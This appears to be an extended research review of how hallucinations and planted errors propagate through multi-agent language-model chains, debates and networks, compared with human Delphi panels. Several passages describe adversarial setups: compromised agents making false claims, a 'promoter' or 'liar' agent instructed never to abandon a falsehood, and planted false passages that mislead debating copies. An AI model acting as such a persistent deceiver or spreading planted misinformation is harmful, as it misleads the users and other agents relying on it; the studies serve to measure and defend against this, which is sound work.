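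The researchers altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output, changing most of them by 15 to 40 percent. They illustrate what happens next with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which should have been $63.1 billion but appears as $71.2 billion:

1. The Researcher's text gives the wrong figure. Anyone with the filing can look it up and see the mistake.
2. The Analyst computes an 8.3 percent increase on the previous year. To check this, a reader needs the correct figures for both years and has to redo the calculation.
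3. The Writer explains that Boeing faced rising costs because of supply chain disruptions. The false number now has a cause, which makes it more believable.
4. The Reviewer approves the report as well reasoned. Its parts do agree with each other, and the Reviewer has no filing to compare them with.

At each stage, the researchers asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the sources, to flag suspicious claims. They also ran a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

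| Text checked | Errors flagged by GPT-4o | Errors flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final version, neither method flagged 23.7 percent of the errors. Singh and Pawar conclude that these errors had become invisible, but some were probably no longer in the text. In a similar chain run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7 percent of the planted errors remained in the final report, mostly because the Writer had left the others out. The number of planted errors therefore shrank along the chain, despite the name "snowball", while those that survived became harder to recognize.

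When the program checked the text after each of the first three agents and passed corrections on, 16.2 percent of the errors survived, compared with 58.4 percent when it checked only once, at the end. The comparison favors early checking, because the final check could only report errors, not correct them.

The first check alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors. The third caught 10.7 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that errors can hardly be recovered once they are part of a narrative, but the earlier checks had already removed most of the errors. Only 24.6 percent were still in the text, and the third check caught roughly four in ten of those.

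### Why some chains reduce errors

Unsupported claims became less common along the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, probably because the later models could check them. A model that has learned how photosynthesis works can recognize a false statement about it, but Singh and Pawar's Writer could get Boeing's costs only from the Analyst.

The tasks also differed. Jamshidi's models took turns rewriting one answer and could see the earlier versions, so a later model could compare them. The financial agents each performed a different task on the text, and they based new statements on a wrong figure.

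The two studies also measured different things. Jamshidi averaged over all claims, while Singh and Pawar followed serious errors. Jamshidi's average could improve even if a few such errors passed through the chain unnoticed. Together, the results suggest that a chain removes the errors that later models can check independently and preserves the rest.

### How the agents are connected

Jamshidi (2026), who also led that chain study, studied networks of agents in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, reading the answers of the agents connected to them. About three-fifths of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the rest were trivia.

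The amplification factor compares the group's hallucination rates at the end and at the start:

amplification = sum of the agents' rates in the last round ÷ sum of their rates in the first round.

A value above 1 means that errors grew as the agents talked. Under attack, which included compromised agents making false claims, the factor depended on the shape of the network:

| Network | Amplification | Hallucination rate |
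|---|---|---|
| Ring, in which agents hear only from their neighbors | 1.18 | 9.1% |
| Fully connected, in which every agent hears from every other | 1.37 | 12.6% |
| Scale-free, in which a few agents have most of the connections | 1.45 | 13.9% |

In a ring, a false claim has to pass through several agents to reach the far side, and any of them can drop it. An agent with many connections can pass the claim to most of the group at once.

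How the agents were connected made less difference in Yu's trials. For Qwen3-8B, final acceptance stayed between 84.4 and 85.6 percent in all three arrangements, probably because every agent searched the same web. For Claude Opus 5, final acceptance was 47.2 percent when all the agents could message each other and 33.7 percent when they formed two separate communities. Limiting which agents can message each other may therefore help, but not if they all read the same contaminated sources.

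Jamshidi's figures need some caution. One compromised agent amplified errors more (1.28) than two working together (1.12), though one would expect the opposite. Without an attack, the amplification factor is 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. Either way, errors grew only when someone introduced them deliberately. Even the undefended groups hallucinated less overall than a single model, at 11.8 against 13.1 percent.

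### Planted and spontaneous falsehoods

Researchers planted the falsehoods they tracked in these experiments, which gave those falsehoods advantages that spontaneous ones lack. Yu's promoter repeated the same claim every round and was instructed never to give it up. A model that invents an answer by itself has no such instruction, and may drop the answer when it reads that its peers disagree. Models may also invent conflicting answers, so that none of them gains from repetition.

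*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a persistent liar can spread a false answer through a group of models. In tests with six models and 143 factual questions, ten copies of a model discussed a question for 16 rounds, and the researchers asked each honest copy privately for its answer. With no liar in the group, 0.6 percent of the honest copies ended with the chosen false answer. One liar raised this to 44.8 percent and three to 60.5 percent.

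The 0.6 percent figure does not show that spontaneous fabrication rarely spreads. The researchers chose questions that a screening model often answered correctly, so the copies were unlikely to fabricate. The researchers also counted only one specific false answer per question, which the screening model almost never gave.

The study does show honest copies passing a falsehood on once someone has introduced it. With three liars present, a copy that had not yet adopted the false answer had a 9 percent chance of adopting it in a given round if no other honest copy held it, and a 66 percent chance if five or more did. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because the model probably knows less about a question on which five copies have already adopted the false answer. Honest peers also gave little protection. On the same questions, a copy alone with one liar adopted the false answer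 45.6 percent of the time, against 39.3 percent in a group of ten with one liar. Huang and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate a question after one or more of them had read a false passage presented as extra information. No copy was told to deceive the others or to stick to its answer. The researchers tested three open-weight models on two forced-choice tasks and one set of open factual questions. They measured accuracy, not fabrication or abstention.

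The study compared each debate with a vote among three copies that had read the same passages but not each other's answers. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of outvoting a misled copy. When one copy in three had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgments it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points under the voting rule. The misled copy sometimes persuaded peers who would have outvoted it without discussion.

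The misled copy disagreed with its peers in 50 to 93 percent of pairings, compared with 7 to 39 percent for the other copies, so its false answer had more chances to be adopted. The answer was not especially convincing, since a copy that disagreed with the misled one was no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other dissenting peer. Order also mattered, with the others adopting the false answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when the misled copy answered last and in at most 17 percent when it answered first.

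True information often spread further than false information. On the commonsense task, giving a true passage to one of the three copies produced 48 to 81 percent of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one copy produced only 25 to 28 percent of the harm of giving it to all three. When most of the copies had read the false passage, debate scored up to 24 points higher than the vote, although Llama-3.3 gained less consistently than the other two models.

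A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable also raised accuracy, by up to 18 points under voting when all three copies had read the false passage. It did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. The warning helped more than Yu's reminder, perhaps because it pointed to the text that was likely to be wrong, while the reminder asked only for independent judgment.

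Becker and colleagues came closer to studying spontaneous error, but they still planted the false passages. They also limited the debates to passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On the forced-choice tasks, these passages hurt a lone model's performance three to seven times as much as the others did.

Two studies that planted no fabrications in their main experiments got different results. Jamshidi and colleagues found that hallucination fell along their chains, while Jang and colleagues found that it rose more often than it fell in the clinical teams they tested. Jang and colleagues did not trace claims from one model copy to another, so the rise could mean that fabrications spread or that the copies made up more of their own.

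## The view that exchange amplifies whatever most models already believe

Copies of one model contain the same information, so if they exchange answers without looking anything up, the group gains no new evidence. On this view, exchange can only change how many copies give each answer, and the answer that most of them gave at the start usually spreads. Fabrication should then fall when most copies start with the correct answer, and rise when most start with the same fabricated one.

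### An average that stays level

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a plain vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, including ones on arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In the vote, the most common first answer won. In the debates, the copies first exchanged answers for two, three or five rounds, under three arrangements, which made nine versions of debate. The table gives average accuracy, with the debate column running from the worst version to the best.

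| Model | One copy | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 65.5–73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 56.7–69.9% |

No version of debate beat the vote on average. For Qwen, though, the vote and the best debate were level on six tests, and the whole gap came from arithmetic, where the vote got 99 percent of the sums right and the debate got 76 percent.

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues represent a model's belief as a count for each possible answer. Suppose a copy of the model starts with a count of two for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 40 percent of the time. It then reads the answers of five copies with the same beliefs and adds one to the matching count for each answer. On average two of the five are right, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes (2 + 2)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.4. Mathematicians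 call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

The same thing happens in an urn with two balls marked "right" and three marked "wrong". Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same kind. With probability 0.4 the urn then holds three right balls out of six, and with probability 0.6 it holds two out of six. The expected share of right balls is

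0.4 × 3/6 + 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

This also holds for every later draw, but only on average. In each urn, the share of right balls drifts and then settles at its own level. Right balls end up in the majority in about 31 percent of such urns. If an urn starts with three right balls and two wrong ones, the right balls lose their majority about 31 percent of the time.

Debate can therefore be less accurate than a vote even when the average copy of the model gets no less accurate. When copies adopt each other's answers, the majority switches from right to wrong on some questions and from wrong to right on others. If the majority starts out right on most questions in a test, there are more questions where it can switch to a wrong answer.

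The theorem requires that a model's peers, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as the model does. This is true of identical copies that all read each other. The theorem also assumes that each copy gives right and wrong answers equal weight. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the main question is whether models weigh answers this way.

Choi and colleagues found that the average copy's accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. Arithmetic looks like an exception. After three rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others' answers, Qwen's group got 67 percent of the sums right, compared with 81 percent for a single copy, so the exchange probably made the average copy less accurate.

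They also tried debates in which a copy that reached the right answer kept it for good. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, and part of the gain is luck, since a copy that guesses gets several tries and keeps its first correct one. In a more practical version, a copy adopted the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 75.8 percent, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote.

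### Following the majority

Suppose someone always adds a ball of the more common kind instead of drawing one. Starting from two right balls and three wrong ones, the right share falls from 2/5 to 2/6 and then 2/7, reaching 10 percent after 15 steps and 2 percent after 95 as it approaches zero. Changing one starting ball from wrong to right, so that the urn has three right and two wrong, makes the right share climb toward 100 percent instead.

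Even a milder preference for the majority can let one kind of ball take over. If the chance of adding each kind is proportional to the square of its number, the chance of adding a right ball is 4/13 instead of 2/5, and the expected share of right balls falls from 40 to 38.5 percent after one step. According to *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types* (2020), copying in proportion to the numbers themselves leaves a random mixture in the long run, while raising them to any power above one leads to a single kind taking over. The kind that starts in the minority can still win, but its chance of winning is lower than its starting share.

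De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured which rule models follow. Groups of 50 copies chose between two options with nothing to recommend either, and one copy at a time saw the others' choices and chose again. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing an option was close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the option's lead (its share minus the other's) and β is the strength of the majority's pull. If 30 of the 50 copies hold an option, its lead is 0.2, and copying in proportion would give it a 60 percent chance. With β at 3.75, a value that described GPT-4 Turbo's groups well, the chance is 82 percent. The more capable models of the time followed the majority more closely than the weaker ones did. None of them had anything else to go on, much like a model asked about an acronym it has never seen.

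Models do have leanings on most real questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In one test, copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying gender by self-identification and by biological sex. Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on self-identification, but when 90 percent of the copies started on biological sex, nearly every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model came to favor renewables from every starting point. The researchers estimate that a majority can persist against the model's own leaning on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma and on 30 percent for ChatGPT.

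These opinions have no correct answers to check against. If knowing a fact acts like a strong leaning, the majority should decide the outcome mainly on questions the models know little about, which is also where they fabricate.

The majority's pull seems more modest on questions that do have answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by running debates among three copies of each. In a control condition, each copy reviewed only its own answer for the same number of rounds. When a debating group started split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. If copies adopted answers in proportion to how many copies first held them, the figure would be about 67 percent. Some of the difference may come from counting only groups that agreed within three rounds.

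Debate changed how much the copies agreed far more than how often they were right. It was more accurate than a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two models and by 0.5 points for the third, though the 0.5-point difference could be chance. The share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher with debate than in the control.

Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as a number of effective voters,

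n = 3/(1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. If the copies err independently, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. After 12 rounds on questions where they had first disagreed, three debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked alone. By then nearly all the debating groups were unanimous. The study used fixed options and numerical answers, so it measured shared error rather than fabrication.

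### Why harmful revisions are hard to filter out

A model could avoid being misled by its peers if it accepted only their good corrections. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that telling good corrections from bad ones is no easier for the model than judging whether its own first answer was right. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so any signal that identifies the harmful revisions also identifies the correct first answers.

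In one of Hu's trials, Qwen2.5-7B was asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, and it correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. When shown that three peers had all chosen the opposite direction, it switched to their answer. To keep its first answer, it would have had to identify that answer as correct.

Hu ran most of these trials on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After a model answered, it saw a planted tally, such as "3 chose (B)", that always contradicted its answer and included no reasons. It then answered again. Hu counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong, which somewhat overstates the benefits of revising.

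Hu measures self-knowledge with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives its two correct answers confidence scores of 9 and 6, and its two wrong ones 7 and 3. Of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, only the 6 and the 7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

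The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 on the multiple-choice questions, depending on the model and the test. Larger models did not do clearly better. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores leveled off at 7 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. On MATH, a set of hard problems with no answer choices, two models scored only 0.58 and 0.62.

None of Hu's filters did better than this:

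- A filter based on confidence caught about 95 percent of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones as well.
- A probe trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.81 to 0.83, within the same range.
- A classifier that read the model's stated reasons for revising scored 0.46, no better than chance.
- Combining the model's stated confidence with two measures of its output probabilities did slightly worse on average than the best of the three alone.

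Hu also tried to change the models' behavior by shifting their activations along the direction that separates correct from wrong answers. Moderate shifts changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. In one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a strong shift reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones, by 63 points versus 30. Hu rejects this as a usable filter because it loses so many good corrections, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable effect.

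An imperfect filter can still be worth using if harmful revisions are common enough. In one batch of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5-7B, 333 were harmful, so blocking all 452 would have left the model with more correct answers than blocking none. That ratio reflects the experiment's design, in which a model that started with the right answer saw only wrong answers from its peers. With more accurate peers, the same filter could block more helpful revisions than harmful ones.

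The models also had to choose an option. If they had been allowed to abstain, a model that could not tell whether it or its peers were right could have avoided giving a wrong answer. It would still have needed self-knowledge to abstain on the right questions.

### Where groups tip

Hu then had groups of models answer the questions and revise their answers three times after seeing the other models' real answers rather than planted ones. The table shows how often the final consensus was correct, with ranges across several runs.

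| Test | Group started mostly wrong | Group started mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0–32% | 71–100% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0–36% | 94–100% |

Groups started mostly wrong on the harder questions, so a vote without discussion would also have failed on many of them. The table alone therefore does not show that exchange caused the errors. The experiments on opinions are better evidence that the starting point itself matters, because the researchers assigned it. In Hu's groups, discussion did not correct the errors on hard questions and often left the group confident in a wrong answer, as it did on 25 to 55 percent of the hard questions in TruthfulQA.

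The tipping point was not at one half. Hu's simplified model puts it at 36 to 39 percent initially correct, depending on the model, and this is close to where the real groups changed over. It lies below half because wrong answers are usually split. Let p be the share of the group that is right, and μ the share of the wrong models that give the most common wrong answer. Let r be the confidence of the wrong models divided by that of the right ones. The two leading answers balance when

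p = μr(1 − p), or p = μr/(1 + μr).

Hu measured an average μ of 0.61 and an average r of 0.95, which gives a tipping point of about 0.37. Showing the models each other's confidence did not change the outcome, so the split among wrong answers probably matters more than r.

In the urn, all the wrong balls were alike, which puts the tipping point at one half, so two right answers among five would lose to three identical wrong ones. But if the three wrong answers all differ, the two right ones are the largest group. By the same formula, three models that each invent a different meaning for PGGB have a μ of one third, and if confidence is equal, the tipping point falls to 25 percent. Majority-following could therefore suppress fabrications that differ and spread those that models share. The tipping point may well be lower on open questions than on questions with printed options, like those Hu's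 groups answered.

The rate at which groups settled on a confident wrong answer stayed flat as they grew from 6 to 24 members. By contrast, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy generally improved as debates grew from two models to six. The findings are compatible because a few extra votes correct scattered mistakes, but further copies of a model that usually gets a question wrong will mostly repeat its error. Mixing models didn't help Hu's groups either. On TruthfulQA, mixed groups got 60 to 66 percent right, while their best member got 71 to 77 percent alone.

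The mix of answers on the panel mattered more. In the trials with planted tallies, models made about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when the panel unanimously gave a wrong answer as when its answers were mixed.

Hu also simulated groups whose members could filter their revisions. On the hardest questions, where wrong members outnumbered right ones by at least four to one, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 still let 41 percent of groups settle on a wrong answer. Preventing nearly all such failures required an AUROC of about 0.96, which none of the tested models reached.

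### When exchange adds information

Critics of the view reply that models do not treat all answers alike. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, accept Choi's theorem as a limiting case. In their tests, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate, much as the theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a lead over the vote from round to round.

They divide the effect of debate into three parts. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. At least one model has the right answer on 18 of the other 30, and none does on the remaining 12. If debate corrects the result on six of the 18, finds a new right answer on one of the 12, and turns three of the 70 wrong, it gets four more questions right than the vote. Debate therefore helps most when a minority of models is right and the others can recognize it.

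Most of the gain that Zhao and colleagues report from ordinary debate comes from one of their eight question sets. Across all eight, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 percent with debate and 71.6 percent with a vote over 20 separate answers. On the set of 60 questions about moral subjects, accuracy rose from 30 to 50 percent. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points, about the same as Batra and colleagues found.

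*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi's theorem alongside a rival one. Under the rival theorem, a group does better in the next round if one of its answers strongly reflects the truth than if none does. This is also true of the urn, since a kind of ball missing at the start can never appear. The stronger claim that debate can beat the initial majority needs further assumptions.

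Training can also make exchange favor correct answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence, rewarding them when it matched their accuracy, and to take their peers' confidence into account. They also started debates from a more varied set of answers, which made it more likely that at least one was right. Their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of reasoning questions. Hu's models had no such training, which may be why seeing their peers' confidence made no difference. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes a similar case for training models to criticize what they read. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that developers can raise the limit, but they do not refute Hu's argument, because the training used correct answers to improve the models' judgment.

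The most important omission from Hu's tallies is the reasoning behind each answer. A worked solution can help even copies of the same model, because checking a step is often easier than finding it. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning shifted Qwen3.5-9B's answers more than twice as much as the answer alone did. But wrong reasoning can also persuade, and a made-up birthday may have no steps to check.

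The debates that Becker and colleagues ran are a clearer case of groups recovering from a bad start. When most of the copies had read a false passage, debate often beat a vote. The copies had already learned some facts that contradicted the passage, so discussion could bring those facts back. If a model has never learned a fact, discussion cannot recover it, and the group needs outside evidence, such as a document or a search result.

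The case for amplification is therefore strongest where models can neither recall nor check the answer. This is an inference, because the main group experiments used small open models, mostly copies of one another, on questions with set answers. Hu's groups also had no option to abstain. With that option, following the majority could spread abstention like any other answer. A model that was alone in giving an answer might then withdraw it, whether it had invented the answer or knew the right one.

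## Whether Delphi panels move toward the truth or only toward each other

Long before language models existed, researchers studied how people revise their answers after seeing other people's. In the 1950s, the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to pool expert judgments without a meeting. Delphi panelists' answers usually move closer together from one round to the next. In RAND's experiments, they also tended to move closer to the truth, but by much less.

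### How a panel works

A typical Delphi study has four steps:

1. Each panelist answers a questionnaire alone, often by giving a number such as a date or a probability.
2. A facilitator summarizes the answers without naming anyone. The summary usually gives the median, which is the middle answer, and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
3. The panelists read the summary and answer again. The facilitator may ask those with extreme answers for their reasons.
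4. After two or more rounds, the facilitator takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's estimate.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gives a reason for each feature. Anonymity keeps dominant people from steering the group, and the written summary filters out irrelevant talk. Because the facilitator calculates the group's estimate, panelists don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to conform.

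Still, the summary gives everyone a number to move toward. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 20, 40, 50, 90 and 110. If everyone then moves halfway to the median of 50, the answers become 35, 45, 50, 70 and 80. The range shrinks from 90 to 45, but the median is still 50, and the mean falls from 62 to 56, further from the true value. Anyone who saw only the second round could easily mistake the agreement for accuracy.

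### RAND's experiments

In 1968, Dalkey's team paid university students to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them. Because everyone understood that the answers were estimates, the experiments measured error rather than fabrication.

First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students saw the median and quartiles and answered again, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Each of the 11 groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on. But first medians that were already very accurate tended to get worse.

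A second try alone apparently didn't produce the gain. One group answered 20 questions again a day later without feedback, and its median improved on nine and worsened on nine. Another group did the same after half an hour, and its median improved on four and worsened on seven. A group that received feedback improved on eight and worsened on five. These differences are small enough to be chance, and when the first group later got feedback, it improved on six questions and worsened on six.

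In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971), Dalkey and Brown tried the method on forecasts. In May 1969, they asked students how many minutes the first American astronaut to leave the landing module would spend on the moon. The answer was 135, and the group medians missed it by a factor of about five on average. Across all the forecasts they could later check, feedback improved 45 group estimates, worsened 14 and left 69 unchanged.

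In groups that received only the usual feedback, the average error fell by just 4 to 5 percent on a logarithmic scale. For forecasts, a typical group estimate went from being off by a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 2.6. The answers drew together much faster. The ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 forecasting questions, by a median factor of 1.8, which implies that the spread shrank by nearly half. Dalkey and Brown call this "overconvergence". A panel's final agreement therefore makes its estimate look more accurate than it is.

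Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed earlier experiments by other researchers. Compared with averaging the answers of people who never saw each other's, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Compared with groups that talked freely, it did better in five, worse in one, and tied in two. It did not consistently beat other structured procedures.

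This is a better record than debate has among language models, where Choi and colleagues found that no version beat a plain vote on average. But counting studies gives a tiny gain as much weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory panels differ in important ways from Delphi as its inventors conceived it. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

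### Who holds firm

To explain the gain, Dalkey divided the students on each question into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts' first answers were usually more accurate than the swingers'. If the swingers move toward the group's average, the average shifts toward the holdouts' answers, and so usually toward the truth.

The five-person panel shows how far this goes. The true value is still 100.

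| Second round | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 20, 40, 50, 90, 110 | 50 | 62 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 35, 45, 50, 70, 80 | 50 | 56 |
| The two best-informed hold firm and the rest move halfway | 35, 45, 50, 90, 110 | 50 | 66 |
| As above, but the person at 40 jumps to 60 | 35, 50, 60, 90, 110 | 60 | 69 |

When the two best-informed panelists keep their answers, the mean improves but the median doesn't. The median changes only if someone crosses it, and a panelist who is moving toward it has no reason to cross it. Since the medians in RAND's experiments did improve, something else must have helped. Dalkey found that among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. This effect was much weaker than the pull of the median, and he could not fully explain it. He suggested that the feedback led students to use knowledge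 they had left out of their first answers.

The holdouts may not have been experts. Their answers clustered around the median, so the summary gave them little reason to change. A group's median is also more accurate than most of its members' answers, so people who started near it would look both firm and well informed even if they knew no more than the others.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, avoided this problem by showing every participant a majority that disagreed with them. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events and had them rate their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. Each participant then read 6 to 18 answers, with reasons, that the researchers had collected from other people, and could revise their own. The researchers selected these answers so that two-thirds always contradicted the participant's.

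Confident participants were about as likely to change their answers as unsure ones. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often. Showing participants more answers did not make their revisions more accurate. The study had no "don't know" option, though a 50 percent confidence rating comes close to one.

The result weakens the idea that experts stick to their answers because they are confident. Knowledge could still make people less likely to change their answers in some way that their confidence ratings don't reflect. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright draw on social psychology to argue that a panelist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. They also argue that Delphi panelists still face some pressure toward consensus, despite the anonymity.

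### Self-ratings and missing answers

RAND's nearest equivalent to "I don't know" was a low self-rating. In several experiments, students rated their knowledge of each question, usually from 1 to 5. The researchers expected students who rated themselves highest to be more accurate than the group as a whole, but Dalkey reported in 1969 that they never were. The correlation between students' ratings and their accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups. RAND continued this work, starting with *The Delphi Method, III*, and its researchers later reported that choosing subgroups by self-rating could improve estimates.

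The average rating for a question was a better guide to accuracy. Separate groups largely agreed on which questions they knew least about, and their estimates were worse on those questions. Estimates were also better when the first-round answers were close together. When they were, and the average rating was at least 3, the group's median was typically off by a factor of only 1.15, compared with about 2.6 when ratings were similar but answers were widely scattered.

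As a group, the students could therefore recognize a hard question, even though their ratings were a poor guide to which of them knew the answer. Dalkey proposed using the average rating and the spread of the answers to judge how much to trust an estimate. A facilitator could also use them to decide when the group should abstain. The best time to measure the spread would be the first round, before feedback has pulled the answers together.

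Panelists who drop out can make a group appear to agree when nobody has changed their mind. In the five-person example, suppose the people who answered 90 and 110 ignore the second questionnaire and the other three repeat their answers. The gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 90 to 30, and the median falls from 50 to 40. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites dropout rates above 90 percent in some studies. Comparing only the people who answered in every round would show how much of the agreement came from people changing their answers.

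Letting panelists skip questions would also reduce the number of answers, but here a missing answer could be an honest admission of not knowing. The estimate should improve if those who skip a question know less about it than those who answer. The students' self-ratings suggest that panelists may not be very good at judging when to skip.

### Reasons, statistics and facts

Dalkey wanted feedback that would move panelists more toward the truth and less toward the median. One idea was to tell panelists only how their estimates ranked in the group, for example above 80 percent of the others, so that they had no number to aim for. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, found that this worked no better than showing them the median and quartiles.

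Sharing reasons didn't help either. In another experiment, students explained any answer that fell outside the middle half of the group's answers, and the researchers gave the whole group a summary of the explanations. The group's estimates improved no more than those of a control group that saw only the statistics. An earlier panel that exchanged reasons was most accurate in the second round and less accurate after that, but it had no control group.

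Adding a relevant fact to the feedback helped considerably. According to figures Dalkey and Brown published later, groups that received one went from being off by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2, while comparable groups given ordinary feedback improved only from 3.3 to 3.1. This supports the claim that a group with little knowledge needs outside evidence. However, the students' reasons were mostly further opinions, and a panel of experts with different sources might have facts to exchange.

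Reasons have had mixed effects among language models. In one set of trials in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), models wrote out their reasoning before answering and shared it with their neighbors in a network. This produced more correct answers than having them justify their answers afterward. It also produced the most agreement, but 30.8 percent of groups agreed on a wrong answer and 30.0 percent on a right one. Shuffling the reasons barely changed accuracy (42.4 percent instead of 43.0 percent), so their content seems to have contributed little to it.

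### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran the full procedure with language models. Each panel had five copies of one model playing different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another model acted as the facilitator, summarizing the estimates and the main arguments without saying who had made them.

The members of each panel converged, as human panelists do. On questions about how much AI would help ransomware attackers, answers from copies of the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after. When different models played the same expert, their answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Each panel read only its own summary, so feedback brought its members closer together but left the panels almost as far apart as before.

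Some models also converged more than people did. A measure of disagreement within a panel fell by a quarter for human experts answering the same questions (from 0.73 to 0.55) and by about three-fifths for Claude Opus 4.1 (from 0.49 to 0.19). GPT-5.1 started at 0.10, so its score had little room to fall.

One question shows how panelists can share an error. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount given by victims who pay, but four of the five panelists on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Exchanging estimates did not correct this. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. The models had misread an ambiguous question rather than fabricated an answer, but their agreement was just as misleading.

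Lorenz and Fritz report high accuracy on a different task, predicting how well AI agents would score on cybersecurity tests. The two leading models were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the panels answered just once in these trials, without feedback. The results show that models can make good estimates from a detailed briefing, but not that Delphi rounds improve those estimates.

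The human result also depends on panelists knowing different things, which is hard to reproduce with copies of one model. In one experiment, Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five experts with five identical "superforecasters", and the estimates changed by only 1.9 to 3.0 points. Two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions. More copies in more roles are therefore unlikely to add much knowledge. This is a reason to doubt the diversity of the panel in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), where the small model GPT-4o-mini played all 50 virtual experts in 40 roles.

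Other kinds of model panel also reach agreement easily. In *AI Consilium* (2026), models playing several roles reviewed a shared report on a medical case and could ask for changes. All the roles accepted the report at the first review in 39.6 percent of 3,040 trials, and eventually in 97.8 percent. Copies of Qwen3.5-27B first objected in every role but nearly always came to agree. The acceptance rates alone don't show whether the reviews made the reports more accurate.

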